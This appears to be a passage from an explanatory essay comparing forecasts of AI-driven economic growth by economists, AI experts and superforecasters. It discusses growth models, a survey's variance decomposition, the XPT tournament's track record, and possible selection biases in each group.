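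Moll and Imas contrast this with predictions from people close to the AI industry. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to plan for the economy to double in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year. But they point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

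## Why superforecasters and domain experts differ, and what their record shows

People who agree that AI will become very capable can still disagree about whether output will then grow by 3 percent a year or by 30 percent. In the XPT, according to Hadshar, the median AI expert gave an 87 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster gave 75 percent. The experts' median probability of a year of 15 percent growth was 25 percent, and the superforecasters' was 2.75 percent. If a superforecaster with both of her group's median forecasts had raised her probability of AGI to 87 percent but kept her view of AGI's effect on output, her growth forecast would have risen only to about 3.2 percent. Only five AI experts answered these questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century cannot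 explain much of it.

### The case for ordinary growth

Economists who expected capable AI but modest growth most often cited slow adoption. Karger and colleagues report that respondents compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Part of the delay comes from reorganisation, because a company that adopts AI must first pay for retraining and new ways of working. National accounts mostly don't count this spending as investment, so the company's costs rise before its measured output does. One economist assumed that official figures would understate productivity growth by 5 percent in the early years and overstate it by 10 percent after 25 to 30 years.

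Slow adoption of AI matters even in a forecast for 2100, because it lowers the peak growth rate as well as delaying it. Suppose AI eventually makes output ten times as large as it would have been without AI. If this takes 10 years, AI adds about 26 percent a year to output. If it takes 30 years, AI adds 8 percent a year, and if it takes 60 years, only 4 percent. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to transform the economy and still think that even one year of 15 percent growth is very unlikely.

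Several economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. US growth averaged 4.06 percent during the long boom from 1951 to 1973, and no ten-year period since 1992–2001 has averaged more than 3.5 percent, according to Karger and colleagues. People who give high forecasts reply that all these economies depended on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. That is a fair objection, but steam engines, electric motors and computers each took over a great deal of human work without causing double-digit growth. Anyone who expects AI to cause it has to explain why AI is different.

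Energy, chips and construction could also limit growth, since power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The usual reply is that a shortage makes it profitable to build more, and that AI and robots could help. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth accelerates more easily than expected and justifies far more investment in AI. With its default settings, GATE predicts 30 percent world growth by 2035, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of notes on published estimates.

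GATE also puts the best level of investment in AI for 2025 at about $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448 billion in capital investments that year, by an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. It seems more likely that the model leaves out much of what holds investors back, such as construction times and the risk of losing their money, than that they are missing an extraordinary opportunity. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

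Legal obstacles are harder to remove with money. According to Cunningham's summary, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent if it halved the AI exposure of the work it covers. A reduction of that size would lower 30 percent growth to about 20 percent. To keep growth near 3 percent, governments would have to block most of AI's valuable uses, or a few that the rest of the economy cannot do without.

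One economist doubted there would be enough demand for the extra output if most of the income from AI went to a few owners. Weak demand could slow growth for years, but owners who don't want to consume their profits can spend them on more machines, which also count as output.

### The case for explosive growth

High forecasts usually start from the supply of labour. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Cunningham's notes include a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI learns to do all human work within 20 years. Growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. Both happen because abundant machines replace scarce workers.

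The bottleneck objection applies here too, because this result depends on automating all the work. Supporters answer that automation has no obvious stopping point once AI and robots can learn new jobs as people do, though nobody knows how long the last few tasks would take to automate.

Automated research could speed growth up further. One superforecaster expected that, after rapid AI progress, total factor productivity would grow as much in a single year as it now does in five to ten. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, so this forecast amounts to 5 to 10 percent, which is still below the XPT's threshold of 15 percent. Reaching that threshold would also require the number of machines to grow rapidly.

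An economist in the same survey was much less hopeful, arguing that science may become harder as quickly as AI gets better at it, so AI would raise productivity growth for a few years before the effect leveled off. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the economist forecast productivity growth of only 2 percent in the late 2040s, because inequality would keep talented people out of research and climate damage would reduce output.

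Supporters of high forecasts can also argue that past growth rates can't rule out a boom, because no economy has ever had workers that companies could copy. But a lack of relevant history justifies uncertainty more than confidence. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation, physical limits or difficulty in controlling AI could prevent such growth. Someone who accepts their estimate and sees a 60 percent chance of such AI arriving in time would put the chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent.

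### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, the economist Cunningham says he thinks forecasters disagree mostly about how quickly AI will improve, rather than about the economics. On this view, they differ less over how quickly companies adopt AI or how well it can replace people.

The published models give him some support. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, estimates that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.71 percent in total over ten years. He assumes that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies can profitably automate 23 percent of those:

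0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

In one forecast, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume that it eventually does all of them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the two forecasts and lists the range of jobs that AI can automate as their first point of disagreement.

But the models also differ in their economics. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on each task it affects, and labour is only part of total costs. If AI took over every task at the same saving, his method would give a total gain of about 15 percent (0.71 / 0.046) over a decade. It includes savings on existing work but not the loop in which AI workers produce more AI workers. Acemoglu could therefore accept Korinek's view of what AI will be able to do and, with the same model, still get ordinary growth.

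In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu present the dispute as one about what happens after capable AI arrives. They contrast AI researchers who expect dramatic change once AI can do most cognitive work with economists who doubt that growth would speed up so much.

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their survey answers. They measured the variance of the growth forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and calculated how much of it came from each kind of disagreement. For economists' forecasts of US growth in 2045–2049, the calculation works as follows:

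1. Start with the two bell curves for each economist, one for the overall forecast and one for the forecast that assumes rapid AI progress.
2. Work out what each economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. Suppose she forecasts 2.5 percent growth overall and 3.5 percent after rapid progress, which she gives a 14 percent chance. Her forecast for the other cases must be (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86, or about 2.3 percent. A similar calculation gives the spread. About 16 percent of the economists gave answers that imply an impossible spread, so the analysis leaves them out.
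3. Combine everyone's curves. The result has a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points, so the total variance is about 4.7.
4. Divide the total into four parts, separating growth within a scenario from differences between scenarios, and each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people.

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 75.3% |
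| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. Economists disagreed roughly sixty times as much about growth in a given scenario as about the scenario itself. Results were similar for AI experts (31.1 and 0.4 percent) and superforecasters (18.2 and 0.3 percent).

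The method can produce the opposite result, as Karger and colleagues show with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario for only 3 percent.

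The real economists differed from this imaginary pair because they expected rapid AI progress to affect growth much less. The published shares imply that they expected growth to be only about 1.4 percentage points higher after rapid progress than otherwise. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a chance between 6.7 and 20 percent. Moving from one end of that range to the other would change an economist's growth forecast by just 0.2 points. Disagreement about AI progress can't change growth forecasts much unless people agree that AI has a large effect on growth.

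If every economist had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same range of probabilities would have produced about three quarters as much variance as their existing disagreement about growth within scenarios. Cunningham's claim may therefore fit people who take explosive growth seriously better than it fits the average economist.

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, which is somewhat stronger than their figures support. Individual economists were almost twice as far apart in the rapid scenario as in the others, but nearly two thirds of their disagreement about growth came from the slow and moderate scenarios, which count for more because they are more likely.

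A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the growth forecasts are for 2045–2049. Two economists could agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about how much it will improve over the next fifteen years, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The survey's forecasts for 2025–2029 avoid this problem, but they cover growth before the date on which the AI scenario is judged.

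Karger and colleagues also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent in this analysis to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating it. Some experts had forecast growth well above the cap, so the results are least informative about people who expect explosive growth. The researchers also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label, but think this had little effect. When respondents departed from the descriptions, they usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

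Much of the dispute with Cunningham depends on what counts as an AI capability. If it means AGI that Bostrom would affirm, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about economics. But the superforecasters were far more doubtful about AI that cheaply replaces human labour. Someone with their median answers could have given 15 percent growth up to a 29 percent chance if such AI arrived, which is below Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds but much closer to them than 2.75 percent is. By this stricter standard, much of the disagreement is about whether AI will become good and cheap enough to replace workers, as Cunningham suggests.

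### Differences within each group

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, forecasters disagreed more within groups than between them. The table gives each group's forecasts of US growth for 2045–2049, with the range that contains the middle half of its answers.

| Group | Median, overall | Middle half, overall | Median if AI progress is rapid | Middle half if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
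| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0–3.0% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 2.1–5.5% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2–3.1% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |

When forecasters assume rapid AI progress, the median growth forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters are 1.3 percentage points apart, but the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts spans almost 7 points. A quarter of the AI experts forecast 3.1 percent or less, which is below the economists' median, so working on AI does not necessarily mean expecting a boom. The AI experts differ from the other groups mainly because a larger minority of them gave very high forecasts.

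The XPT teams had similar internal arguments. One team, which Hadshar quotes, said its members disagreed about AI timelines because some projected the rapid progress of the previous year or two into the future, while others remembered that AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions about it had failed.

### The tournament's record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

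| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But the results are closely related, because language models improved faster than expected and so did better on all four tests. They are better treated as one large surprise, or perhaps two, which still favours the experts.

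The superforecasters did better on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

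Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. World output also changes slowly, which is a good reason to expect ordinary growth over the next year or two. The trend rule is less helpful for later decades because its forecast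 depends on which trend is extended. Extending the trend in output gives 3 percent growth, but if the trend in AI continues, machines will be able to do most human work.

Underestimating AI is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low growth forecast only if more capable AI leads to faster growth. A typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI, but kept the same view of its effects, would hardly raise her growth forecast. The Olympiad result matters more if it greatly raises the chance of AI that can replace workers cheaply. Solving mathematics problems is some evidence for this, but most jobs also require other abilities, and many involve physical work.

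### Growth since 2022

Economic growth has stayed ordinary while AI has improved. US output grew 2.9 percent in 2023, 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. World growth was close to 3 percent in each of those years, and the IMF expects 3.1 percent for 2026. The first official estimate of US growth for all of 2026 is due early next year.

Both the sceptics and nearly everyone else expected these figures. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave explosive growth a 3.4 percent chance each year, the rate implied by Manifold's price for 2043, and another gave it 0.04 percent, the rate implied by the superforecasters' median. The first would have given four years without explosive growth an 87 percent chance, and the second would have given them 99.8 percent. Four such years therefore raise the odds that the second forecaster is right, rather than the first, by a factor of only 1.15. Those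 years are even weaker evidence against someone who expected the yearly chance to be close to zero until AI could replace workers.

A year of ordinary growth is stronger evidence against forecasts with near deadlines than against those with distant ones. The side betting on 15 percent US growth by the end of 2033 loses about a seventh of its remaining time with each such year, while a forecaster with a deadline of 2100 loses little more than a hundredth. Ordinary growth since 2022 is also evidence against the view that better benchmark scores would quickly show up in GDP. Those who expect growth to accelerate only once AI can do whole jobs without people can reply that their view has hardly been tested yet.

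Resolved questions provide almost no evidence so far of how accurate these forecasts are, because most questions about growth of 15 or 30 percent have deadlines in the 2030s or later. Manifold's market on 30 percent world growth before 2027 is one of the first due to resolve, and it looks almost certain to resolve no. Traders gave such growth a 3 percent chance in July 2025, so a no would make them almost exactly as accurate on this question as people who thought it impossible.

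### How selection could bias each group

Superforecasters earned the title by accurately answering questions that resolved quickly. Most of those Karger and colleagues surveyed had finished in the top 2 percent in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Others had done well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Later research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so they were not just lucky.

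But such contests may favour people who expect little to change, because over a year or two little usually does. They are also a poor test of very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 percent chance to each of 30 independent events that really have a 3 percent chance. There is a 40 percent chance that none of them happens, and her record would then look better than that of someone who correctly said 3 percent. A group selected this way could be excellent at ordinary questions and still give too little probability to unprecedented events.

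AI experts may lean the other way. People who think AI will change the world have more reason to study it or work at an AI company than people who think it is just another technology. Working in the field gives them knowledge, but it also surrounds them with colleagues who made the same choice, and some of them would profit if AI succeeded. They also rely on some of the same forecasts. One XPT team, again quoted by Hadshar, recommended deferring somewhat to Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus forecast because they had put a lot of thought into the question. When forecasters follow this advice, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently.

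Economists who study AI probably also chose the subject because they find it important. But their training emphasises the long record of steady growth in rich countries, which could make them slow to recognise a break from that trend. These two influences may partly cancel out in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

The tournament results are consistent with each group having a general bias about how fast technology advances. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. A general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would produce this pattern, so the experts' better AI forecasts don't prove that they understood AI better. The superforecasters' better climate forecasts may likewise reflect a general tendency to expect slow change.

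Grouping people by accuracy instead of profession doesn't resolve the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found almost no relationship between that accuracy and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.
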